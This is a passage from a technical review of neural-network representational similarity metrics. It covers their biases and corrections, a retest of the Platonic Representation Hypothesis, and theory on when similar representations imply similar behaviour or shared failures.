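This happens because the patterns for any two inputs are almost perpendicular in a very wide random layer. The layer's Gram matrix, which holds the dot products between these patterns, therefore has large values on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Two such matrices look alike because in both of them every input resembles itself far more than it resembles any other.

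Real layers have a lower baseline, because their units are correlated and a few directions carry most of the variance. The participation ratio, a common estimate of the effective number of dimensions, is the square of the sum of the directions' variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. Repeating the derivation with unequal variances gives the same formula with the participation ratio in place of d. The table shows the approximate CKA for several cases. In the middle column, the two layers share a real signal, and their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs.

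| Number of inputs | Unrelated layers, 4,096 effective dimensions | True CKA of 0.25, 4,096 effective dimensions | Unrelated layers, 50 effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.0005 |

With 200 inputs, a real similarity is almost impossible to distinguish from none. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA of partly similar layers approaches 1 as the layers get wider. This matters most when an assessor compares a pair of wide models with a pair of narrower ones, since the wider pair may score higher just because it is wider.

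Murphy and colleagues show the effect on real data. They used CKA to compare two image classifiers with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures. They then shuffled the recordings so that a classifier's response to one picture was paired with a person's response to another. With magnetoencephalography recordings, CKA was the same whether or not the pictures matched, and with functional MRI it was only slightly higher when they did. Without the shuffled comparison, a researcher might have concluded that the classifiers process pictures much as people do.

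The baseline varies by metric. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, similarity scores based on Procrustes distance rose with width, as CKA did. The average correlation from CCA was highest when the number of units was close to the number of inputs, and PWCCA approached its maximum beyond that point. SVCCA was largely unaffected because it first reduced each layer to a small, fixed number of directions. RSA stayed near zero. Nearest-neighbour overlap has the chance level given earlier, k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

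### Debiased CKA

The diagonals of the Gram matrices cause most of the inflation, so the usual correction removes them. Kornblith and colleagues added the corrected version, debiased CKA, to an updated edition of their paper, but Murphy and colleagues report that researchers have continued to publish results from the uncorrected one.

1. Compute both Gram matrices and replace their diagonals with zeros. Call the results A and B.
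2. Multiply A and B entry by entry and add up the products. Then correct for the matrices' averages, which takes the place of ordinary centring:

   S(A, B) = sum of products + (total of A × total of B) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n − 2) × R,

   where R multiplies each input's row total in A by its row total in B and adds up the results.
3. Divide by the same quantity for each matrix with itself:

   debiased CKA = S(A, B) / √(S(A, A) × S(B, B)).

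Debiased CKA is close to zero on average for unrelated layers, and can be slightly negative. In the earlier example, where one model arranged four inputs in a square and the other in a rectangle, debiasing lowers CKA from 0.78 to about 0.59. In Murphy and colleagues' brain data, debiased CKA was zero for shuffled recordings. When the pictures matched, a small similarity remained for functional MRI but none for magnetoencephalography.

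Debiasing corrects only for the effect of width and sample size, and only for CKA. It doesn't correct for an assessor trying many layers and reporting the best result.

### Searching for the best match

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best score will be by chance. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average for two 10-layer models (100 pairs) and about 3.2 for two 32-layer models (1,024 pairs). Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of comparisons, but deeper models still have more chances to find a match. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so this fault often occurs together with the one caused by width.

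Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with simulated models whose layers contained only random numbers. The highest CKA between two models rose steadily as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128. Correcting the score of each layer pair separately did not solve the problem, because the best of many corrected scores is still unusually high.

They propose null calibration, which works for any similarity metric and can also correct for the search:

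1. Compute the score for the two models in the ordinary way.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model's matrix, so that each input's representation in one model is paired with a different input's representation in the other. Compute the score again, and repeat with at least 200 different shuffles.
3. Combine the real score with the shuffled ones and find a threshold τ that only the top 5% exceed. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores.
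4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1:

   calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

If the researcher searched many layers for the highest score, step 2 has to repeat that search for each shuffle. Each shuffle puts the inputs into the same new order in every layer of the second model. The researcher then recomputes the score for every pair of layers and keeps the highest, so the threshold is based on the best chance matches rather than typical ones. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles take about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on a consumer graphics card.

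In the table above, with 10,000 inputs, the partly similar layers have a CKA of 0.47 and unrelated layers have 0.29. Rescaling with 0.29 as the threshold gives (0.47 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29), or about 0.25, which is the true value. In practice the threshold is slightly above the average chance score, so the result is slightly lower. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA when they compared single pairs of layers.

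Calibration guarantees that two unrelated models will score above zero no more than 5% of the time, provided the inputs are interchangeable. If the inputs include ten questions about each of 100 documents, for example, the researcher has to keep each document's questions together when shuffling. Gröger and colleagues also note that similarity has no true scale to check the results against. A calibrated score of 0.25 is evidence of some relationship, but it doesn't indicate how much of what the models have learned is the same.

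### Outliers and harmless changes

Calibration can only lower a positive score or leave it unchanged. It therefore cannot help if the score is too low in the first place. In Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, the main theorem shows how easily this can happen. Take a representation, make an exact copy, and move one input in the copy further and further away from the others. Linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

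(1 / (n − 1)) × (the input's squared length / the average squared length) × √(participation ratio),

where the lengths refer to the centred original. For 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and an input of typical length, the limit is about 0.001, even though 9,999 of the inputs have not moved relative to one another. The distant input dominates the copy's Gram matrix, and CKA compares little else. Debiasing removes the distant input's product with itself but not its products with the other inputs.

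The change need not affect what the network does, because the next layer's output stays exactly the same if that layer gives no weight to the direction in which the input moved. The theorem also covers moving a whole group of inputs. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved all the images in one category further from the rest, without crossing the boundaries between categories. CKA between the original and altered versions quickly fell to nearly 0, but the same linear classifier still classified both with more than 90% accuracy. Moving only one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, though they had to move it much further.

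Copying units lowered CKA to 0.78 in the earlier example. *Contravariance Theory* proves that copying alone can bring linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero, even if the networks compute the same function from the same underlying features. Suppose two networks each hold the same two uncorrelated features, with equal variance. One network has 100 copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and the other has the reverse. Their CKA is about 0.02, but a linear readout can recover both features from either network, so the two could give the same answer to every input.

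Davari and colleagues also changed CKA scores deliberately, by retraining a classifier to keep its original outputs while the scores between its layers moved towards a chosen pattern. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.4% after they made all its layers as dissimilar as possible, and 85.5% after they made them as similar as possible. They could also make a chart of the scores look like a Christmas tree or a carrot. These comparisons were within one network, but they show that a developer who wanted a model to look different could probably lower its scores without changing its behaviour much.

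It is less clear how often such changes occur by accident. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter some of them, and they do not recommend abandoning CKA. But they cite Nguyen and colleagues, who found that a few dominant inputs had produced a pattern of high similarity among the later layers of large networks. Davari and colleagues recommend using several metrics, including Procrustes distance, and stating what kind of similarity each one measures. Another simple check would be to remove the most extreme inputs and repeat the comparison. Either precaution could still fail to identify some harmless differences, since Procrustes distance is also sensitive to stretching and duplication.

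### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks may also have similar representations because they received the same inputs. Two photographs of a bright sky have similar pixels, and the first layers of almost any network will represent them similarly, whether or not the network has learned anything. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of a network trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels, and one not trained at all.

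Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat the similarity between the inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate without a direct connection. They remove it as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of inputs from the raw data, such as pixels. The results form a table K⁰.
2. Compute the same kind of table, K, for each network's representations.
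3. Find the multiple of K⁰ that best fits each network's table, and subtract it. The remainder, K − αK⁰, is the part of the network's table that the raw inputs do not explain.
4. Compare the two remainders with CKA or RSA. CKA requires an extra adjustment first, because the subtraction can leave a table that is not a valid Gram matrix.

In one example, Cui and colleagues compared the first layers of two networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise, and then the first layers of two related trained networks. The correction lowered CKA from 0.99 to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and from 0.95 to 0.72 for the trained pair. The scrambled pair still scored well above zero, so the correction had not removed all the similarity that came from the inputs.

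Cui and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish 50 pairs of related networks from random ones. At the fourth of the networks' eight stages, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the related pairs, depending on how they made the random networks. The corrected version identified all of them. From the fifth stage onwards, neither version identified more than a few. This may be because the method assumes that input similarity adds to each network's table in direct proportion, which is less plausible after many layers of processing. Cui and colleagues also suggest that the related networks had learned different categories, so their later layers did differ.

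Similarity was still only weakly related to performance after the correction. Cui and colleagues measured how similar 50 image classifiers were to the most accurate one, and checked whether the less similar classifiers also differed more from it in accuracy on distorted images. The rank correlation was 0.139 with ordinary CKA and 0.145 with the corrected version.

Subtracting input similarity could even make joint failure harder to predict. The two classifiers in the earlier example both recognised cows partly by the grass around them. Images full of grass also have similar pixels, so the correction may remove part of the evidence that the classifiers share this weakness. A resemblance should count only if it affects the models' answers, and the correction doesn't use the answers.

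Null calibration still counts similarity that comes from the input itself as real, because shuffling breaks the whole link between the two models' representations of each input, including that similarity. Gröger and colleagues did find calibrated CKA near zero for unrelated random networks that received the same inputs, but those inputs were random numbers, which have much less structure than photographs.

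### Which inputs the assessor chooses

A score can also be high because the inputs fall into obvious categories. Two image classifiers that can tell dogs from cars will both represent dogs as similar to other dogs and different from cars. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that this agreement dominates CKA whenever the images span many categories, so that CKA mostly measures whether both models are competent at the task. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* explains that images in the same category form blocks of high values in each model's Gram matrix, which centring does not remove.

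A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two networks represent images in ten equally common categories. In both, half of the variance separates the categories, and they arrange the categories in the same way. The other half distinguishes individual images within a category, and here the two networks have nothing in common. Separating ten equally distant categories takes nine directions. If the differences between individual images are spread evenly over 90 other directions, and there are enough inputs to make chance correlations negligible, then

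CKA = (0.5²/9) / (0.5²/9 + 0.5²/90) = 0.91.

If all the images came from one category, CKA would be 0. The score is so high because CKA gives extra weight to strong directions, and the differences between categories are concentrated in a few of them. But the score barely reflects how the models represent individual images. When two models each misclassify a small share of images, whether they misclassify the same ones may depend on those individual representations.

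Both papers come from a 2026 contest run by Re-Align, a workshop on comparing representations. In the first part, teams chose 1,000 images on which a fixed collection of vision models would have the lowest average CKA. In the second, they chose the 20 models with the most similar representations. *Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries in both parts, used only images of dog breeds for the first. These images revealed disagreements between different types of network that a broader set had hidden. In the second part, the most similar models had the lowest capacity. The paper suggests that small models lack the capacity to represent images in distinctive ways, so they represent only what the task requires. This conflicts with Huh and colleagues' prediction that larger models will be more alike, although the contest covered only vision models and one metric.

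Null calibration doesn't remove the effect of categories, because an ordinary shuffle mixes dogs with cars. An assessor could instead shuffle the images only within each category. In the calculation above, the shuffled scores would then also be about 0.91, and the calibrated score would be about zero. This method needs category labels, and it wouldn't remove the effect of groups that the labels don't identify.

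Even the ranking of model pairs by similarity can change with the inputs. Ciernik and colleagues, in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured CKA between 64 vision models on 23 image collections. For every two collections, they correlated the model pairs' scores on one with their scores on the other. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. At that average, scores on one collection account for about 57% of the variation in scores on another. Scores were fairly stable for pairs with very high or very low average similarity, but varied more for those in the middle. The results for aircraft photographs and two medical collections were inconsistent with almost all the others.

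An assessor who wants a backup for a system that reads medical scans therefore needs to compare the models' representations on medical scans rather than everyday photographs. The scans don't need labels.

### Retesting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues reported that language and vision models become more similar as the language models improve. Larger language models are also wider and deeper, so the faults of the metrics could produce the same trend. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with null calibration, using 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions and 12 language models and 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. The ratio of units to inputs reached 8 in the widest models. For each pair, Gröger and colleagues searched all the layers for the best match, as Huh and colleagues had done, and then calibrated the result. The table shows how strongly similarity correlated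 with the language models' ability.

| Metric | Correlation with ability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with the RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity score | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

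The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Most of the trend disappeared for the global metrics, which use the whole arrangement of the inputs. Debiased CKA already allows for width, so its drop from 0.65 to about zero suggests that the search for the best layers caused much of the trend that remained after allowing for width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that calibrated CKA does not increase systematically with model size. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but debiased CKA measures much the same thing and shows no trend after calibration, so any remaining increase is probably weak.

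All 204 pairs of models were still more similar than chance on both kinds of metric after calibration. But calibration removed most of the evidence that global similarity grows with ability, which was the main claim of the hypothesis.

Agreement on nearest neighbours did continue to grow after calibration, which had little to correct because the chance level was only about 0.01. Gröger and colleagues also used a version of the RBF kernel that is very sensitive to the exact distances between close neighbours, and found no similarity beyond chance for most pairs of models. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs were close together, but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a complete shared geometry. They found the same pattern in comparisons of language models with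 video models.

A follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), disputes the emphasis on neighbourhoods. It points out that nearest-neighbour overlap differs from CKA both in being local and in ignoring distances, so comparing the two metrics can't show which difference matters. Finding out required a global measure that also ignored distances.

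The measure is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest possible set of links that connects all the inputs, and for 1,024 inputs it has 1,023 links. On the same 204 pairs of models, with the same calibration, this share also tended to rise with the models' capacity. Every pair was more similar than would be expected by chance.

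Next, You and colleagues required the models to agree on distances too. After putting the two models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link or shared neighbour the weight

exp(−|log(distance in one model) − log(distance in the other)| / t).

A smaller t makes the test stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1, and almost zero at t = 0.01. The table shows how much of the original calibrated similarity remained on average.

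| Strictness | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% |
| t = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| t = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline was inevitable, because a stricter test gives every mismatch a lower weight. But the increase with model capacity also weakened for both the local and the global measure, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them. The results were similar with a different distance measure, and when they compared language models with video models.

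The evidence for global convergence is weaker than this suggests, because the spanning tree partly depends on the nearest neighbours. The tree always includes the link from each input to its single nearest neighbour, so two models that agree on close neighbours will share many links even if they arrange distant groups differently. This may partly explain the rank correlation of 0.968 between the two measures across the 204 pairs. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

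Both studies compare language models with vision or video models. Neither tests whether agreement on neighbours also grows between two language models, which is the comparison that matters to people who use one chatbot to check another.

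## Whether similar representations must produce similar behaviour

Debiasing and calibration remove some of the faults in similarity scores. But even knowing for certain that two networks' representations are alike, or that they differ, leaves open what this implies about the networks' answers. For very simple networks, the implication can be derived exactly with mathematics.

### The two-layer linear network

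A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the representation, and then multiplies the representation by a readout matrix W₂:

output = W₂W₁x.

Let Q be any invertible matrix. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ gives

output = W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

Every output stays the same, but the representation changes from W₁x to QW₁x. The square and the rectangle in the earlier example differ by a Q that triples the first unit, and their linear CKA is only 0.78. In a representation with 100 equally strong directions, stretching one of them far enough lowers CKA to 0.1 without changing any output.

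CCA is invariant to this change, but a hidden layer with spare units can also carry information that the readout ignores. Suppose two networks represent the same 10 useful directions, and each also represents 90 directions that its readout gives zero weight. If the two sets of 90 are uncorrelated, the average canonical correlation is only 0.1, even though the outputs can be identical.

Changing the behaviour without changing the representation is even easier. Replacing W₂ with −W₂ and keeping W₁ the same reverses the sign of every output, but every similarity metric still gives a perfect score. This works for any network whose final step is linear.

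### Which solutions fix the representation

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every combination of W₁ and W₂ that reaches the lowest possible error on a training set. They distinguish four classes of solution. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

| Class of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Representation of the training inputs |
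|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares | Size of W₂W₁ | Almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the representation plus size of W₂ | Fixed, apart from rotation |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Fixed, apart from rotation |

Braun and colleagues showed how little the first two classes constrain representations. For a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, they found an optimal solution whose representations of the items form the outline of an elephant. When they moved networks randomly among the optimal solutions, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably in the first two classes, even between networks that computed the same function, but stayed constant in the other two. The fixed representations of those other two classes generally differ, though, so a network from one can compute the same function as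 a network from the other and the pair can still get an imperfect score.

The fixed classes matter because they resist errors in the weights. For example, a network with one hidden unit can multiply its input by 4 using the weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 2, or w₁ = 8 and w₂ = 0.5. Noise in the input has the same effect on both versions, since both multiply it by 4, but noise in the weights affects them differently. An error in either weight is multiplied by the other weight, so for an input of 1 and small, independent errors of equal variance, the average squared error in the output is proportional to w₁² + w₂². This is 8 for the first version and 64.25 for the second.

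With many hidden units, the same trade-off applies to every direction in the representation. Braun and colleagues prove that only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error under weight noise. In these solutions, the training data determine how strong each direction is relative to the others, so the representation reflects the task. Robustness to input noise imposes no such constraint, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁. Low error on a second dataset doesn't impose one either, so in these networks a network's representation of the training inputs can't be used to predict how well it will do on new ones, which is what an assessor concerned about untested inputs would want to know.

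The proofs cover all optimal solutions but do not show which ones training tends to produce. Braun and colleagues note that ordinary training may favour solutions with small weights. If so, similarity scores would be more informative about real networks than the general result implies.

### Nonlinear networks

Braun and colleagues then trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network used ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Starting from small weights, it learned a representation that reflected the ten digits. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image.

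They also made changes that preserve the network's output for every possible input, such as duplicating a unit and halving the readout weights of both copies, or adding idle units, which have no readout weight. These changes could also produce a similarity structure unrelated to the digits. As in the linear case, networks with rescaled, duplicated or idle units lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the originals. Duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

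A small example shows how idle units can mislead a metric. The XOR task is to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Here are three ReLU networks that solve it:

- A computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).
- B computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).
- A+ is network A with two extra hidden units, which are B's units made ten times stronger. Its readout gives them no weight.

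| Pair | Answers to the four XOR inputs | Function on all other inputs | Linear CKA on the four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Same | Different | 0.04 |
| A and A+ | Same | Same | 0.05 |
| A+ and B | Same | Different | 1.00 |

The low score for A and B would have been a useful warning, because on the untested input (0.5, 0.5), A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. But A and A+ score almost as low, although they give the same answer to every possible input. A+ and B have a nearly perfect score, although they also disagree on (0.5, 0.5).

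Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, found the same pattern in networks that had learned XOR by gradient descent. The trained two-unit networks fell into two families with nearly uncorrelated similarity structures. Adding units could make networks that computed the same function look unrelated, and could also make networks that computed different functions look alike. They prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes alters the representation only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. Networks with more spare units allow more of these changes. Under certain conditions, choosing the solution with the smallest norm can remove this freedom, and each feature's strength then reflects its contribution to the output. In the example, this choice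 would exclude A+, because its idle units increase the norm without changing the output.

### When similarity does guarantee shared behaviour

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict these examples: representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, though not necessary. Their definitions explain the difference. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar for a task with answers Y if

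I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

This means that once either representation is known, the other adds no information about the answer Y. The two are representationally similar if, once either is known, the other adds no information about the whole input X.

Representational similarity implies functional similarity on every task whose answer depends only on the input. Representational similarity is itself functional similarity on the task of reconstructing the input. If neither representation adds information about the input to what the other contains, neither can add information about an answer derived from that input. The converse is false because two networks can keep the same information about the answer but discard different irrelevant details, such as the background of a photograph.

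The theorem does not cover the example in which −W₂ replaces W₂, because functional similarity in this sense concerns what an ideal readout could extract from each representation. Almudévar and Ortega say that the networks' own readouts need not give identical predictions. The two networks in the example hold the same information, so ideal readouts would give the same answers, including the same mistakes, but the networks' actual readouts give opposite answers.

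Real metrics do not meet the theorem's other condition either, which is that the two representations hold identical information. Metrics such as CKA measure geometry and almost never give a perfect score. A near-perfect score is not enough to establish the condition, since models Y and Z had a CKA of 0.99 although Z lacked half of Y's information. It is not necessary either, because the square and the rectangle hold identical information despite their lower CKA.

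Almudévar and Ortega also proved a version of the theorem that is closer to practice, in which only a restricted set of transformations, such as linear ones, can extract information. They tested it on 58 image classifiers, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. They measured representational similarity as the share of one layer's variance that a transformation of the other could reproduce, and functional similarity as the accuracy retained after stitching. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of retaining more than 95% of the accuracy also approached 1, but many pairs with low similarity retained their accuracy too. All the comparisons were between networks of the same general type, and none used Transformers.

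At best, the theorem supports rejecting a pair of models because their similarity score is very high. It does not support a claim that a pair is diverse, because a low score would imply different behaviour only if similarity were necessary for shared behaviour.

### Models with nearly the same outputs

Language models might seem to escape this problem, because they output a probability for every possible next token, which constrains them much more than a single answer would. For the final hidden layer, a known theorem does provide a link. Suppose the model computes the probability of answer y to input x as

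p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (sum of the same expression over all answers),

where f(x) is the final representation and g(y) is a list of readout weights for that answer. If two such models with equally wide final layers give exactly the same probabilities for every input and answer, their representations must be the same up to an invertible linear transformation. This requires more possible answers than units, among other conditions, which is usual in language models.

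*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that two models can have dissimilar representations however slightly their output probabilities differ. The paper measures this difference with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. In its construction, each input's representation points towards the readout weights for the most probable answer. The second model arranges the answers in a different order, so the two models agree on the top answer but not on the runners-up. As the readout weights grow, both models give almost all the probability to the top answer, and the disagreement over runners-up hardly affects the KL divergence. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the models' representations never exceeded 0.001.

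Something similar happened with image classifiers that had only two units in the final hidden layer. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and a retrained version placed them between cars and horses. The average canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55, although their test losses were similar. But the KL divergence between their output distributions was about 1.1, so this is evidence about models that perform equally well, not models that behave almost identically. The classes each network ranks second could also matter for joint failure, because if both misclassify a truck, one may be more likely to answer "ship" and the other "horse".

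In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), the researchers found a measure of outputs that does constrain representations. Logits are the scores f(x) · g(y) before the model turns them into probabilities. If two models' logits are close enough on average, their average canonical correlation must be high. KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no answer has a probability below some minimum τ. In that case

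(logit distance)² ≤ (4 × (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. We can then infer almost nothing about the representations from even a tiny KL divergence.

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. On one artificial dataset, students trained with KL divergence matched their teachers' accuracy of 99.9%, but the average canonical correlation between student and teacher representations was only 0.58. Students trained to match the logits instead reached a correlation of 0.999. An assessor who saw only the score of 0.58 might accept a student trained with KL divergence as an independent check on the teacher, even though it was trained to copy the teacher.

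### Hard tasks and minimal networks

All these constructions rely on the task not fully constraining the network, and a harder task might constrain it more. *Contravariance Theory* develops this idea for networks with no redundant units.

In this theory, two networks' layers are weakly aligned if a linear transformation and a shift turn one into the other, and strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from rescaling. A task's difficulty is the smallest number of nonlinear units, m, that a layer needs to reach a given error. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinear step, every unit whose nonlinearity affects the task must match a unit in the other network. In a layer with d units, the fraction that match is therefore at least m/d. If a task needs at least 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% must match.

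A further theorem is that if two minimal networks are weakly aligned at their final layer, their earlier layers must be strongly aligned, apart from exceptional cases. The proof works backwards one layer at a time, using the fact that a minimal network has essentially only one way to produce a given next layer.

If real networks met these conditions, a low score from a metric based on linear prediction would be good evidence that two networks compute different functions, which is the evidence needed to claim that they are diverse. But the theory also implies that such diversity would be rare, because networks that solved the same hard task equally well would tend to have the same units.

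It isn't known how closely real networks meet the conditions. *Contravariance Theory* leaves open whether trained networks are minimal and whether training avoids the exceptional cases. Its guarantee for approximate alignment also weakens quickly with depth. If a mismatch can double at each layer going backwards, its square can grow about a millionfold over ten layers, so the guarantee disappears unless the final layers match almost perfectly. Even then, duplicated units could distort RSA and CKA scores. In Transformers, the unit-by-unit result applies inside the attention and feed-forward parts but not to the residual stream, the running total passed from layer to layer.

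Weight noise, a minimum norm and minimality all restore the link between function and representation by excluding redundancy. An assessor relying on these results would need evidence that both models had little redundancy, and a similarity score does not provide it.

### Unchanged scores and different robustness

A trained network can also change in ways that the usual metrics miss. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained 40 small networks to recognise MNIST digits. Half were trained with an additional objective that pushed hidden units to specialise in particular digits. In the other 20, the ordinary networks, many units responded to several digits. The table gives each group's average similarity to the ordinary networks and its average accuracy.

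| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes score | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Accuracy on clear images | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

By these metrics, the specialised networks were as similar to the ordinary ones as the ordinary ones were to each other, with no statistically significant differences. But the two kinds used their units differently, and the specialised networks were less accurate on blurred images, which neither kind had trained on. An assessor could not have predicted the lower accuracy from the similarity scores.

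The evidence on robustness is weak. The difference in accuracy was significant when Bertram and colleagues averaged over the heavier levels of blur, but not at any single level. The additional objective also changed how sharply units responded and how they connected, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause of the difference. The experiment also compared average accuracy, which does not determine how often two networks fail on the same images. Two networks with accuracies of 32% and 28% could fail together on anywhere from 40% to 68% of the images.

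### Averages and rare failures

Even with minimal networks and identical readouts, a high similarity score would not show whether the representations are similar on the inputs where failures occur. The score summarises all the comparison inputs, but failures may occur on only 1% of them. Nearest-neighbour overlap, for example, is an average over inputs. It can be 0.99 if overlap is perfect on 99% of the inputs and zero on the 1% where failures occur, or if overlap is perfect on that 1% and slightly lower elsewhere.

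RSA and CKA compare pairs of inputs, which gives rare inputs even less influence. If 1% of inputs cause failures, about 98% of pairs contain none of those inputs and only 0.01% contain two. An input with an extreme representation can still dominate CKA, but the inputs that cause failures need not have extreme representations.

Suppose two networks each represent an image by a single number and answer "cat" if it is positive and "dog" if it is negative. They classify 10,000 images, half of each animal, and each gets 100 wrong, divided equally between cats and dogs. With only one unit, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two networks' numbers. Consider two possibilities:

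- The networks fail on different images, and all their numbers are exactly 1 or −1. They disagree on 200 images, so the correlation is 1 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.96 and CKA is 0.92. They never fail together.
- The networks fail on the same 100 images, but each network's numbers also vary randomly around 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. This variation almost never changes an answer. The correlation is 1/1.04, so CKA is again 0.92. Every failure is a joint failure.

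With these error rates, the joint failure rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1%, and a CKA of 0.92 is compatible with both extremes. Measuring CKA on more inputs of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not narrow that range.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that measures such as CKA and CCA quantify how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, on average, over a range of possible tasks. Two networks could therefore score as similar because their readouts agree on most of those tasks, yet disagree on the one people use them for.

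A similarity score averaged over all inputs can limit how differently two networks behave on rare inputs only if the score is almost perfect. In the example, suppose the first network's numbers are all exactly 1 or −1. The second network can give a different answer only if its number differs from the first network's by at least 1. The share of such images cannot exceed the average squared difference between the two networks' numbers. To guarantee that the networks disagree on at most 0.1% of images, and so share at least nine-tenths of their failures, that average must be at most 0.001. If both sets of numbers have a variance of 1, this corresponds to a CKA of about 0.999, well above the 0.976 that Bertram and colleagues found between networks of the same design. In real networks, the images that cause errors often lie close to the boundary between categories, where a much smaller difference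 can change the answer, so the score would have to be even higher.

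## Whether similarity scores track agreement between trained models

Researchers can construct networks whose internal similarity is almost unrelated to how similarly they behave, but ordinary training may rarely produce such networks. To check, researchers score how similar the representations of many trained models are, measure how similarly the models behave, and correlate the two. The correlations range from about zero to 0.9, depending mostly on which models the researchers compare and what they count as behaviour.

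### Changes that matter and changes that don't

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) introduced the method that later studies built on. They argue that a metric should respond to changes in a representation that affect what the network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

A test of specificity compared copies of BERT, an older language model used mainly for classifying text, that differed only in their random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights. Such copies usually make very similar predictions on familiar data, so a specific metric should rate their corresponding layers as close. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) rated the seventh layers of two copies as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA did better, rating the two seventh layers as closer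 to each other than to layers three steps away. Procrustes distance did so only when the other layers were four or five steps away.

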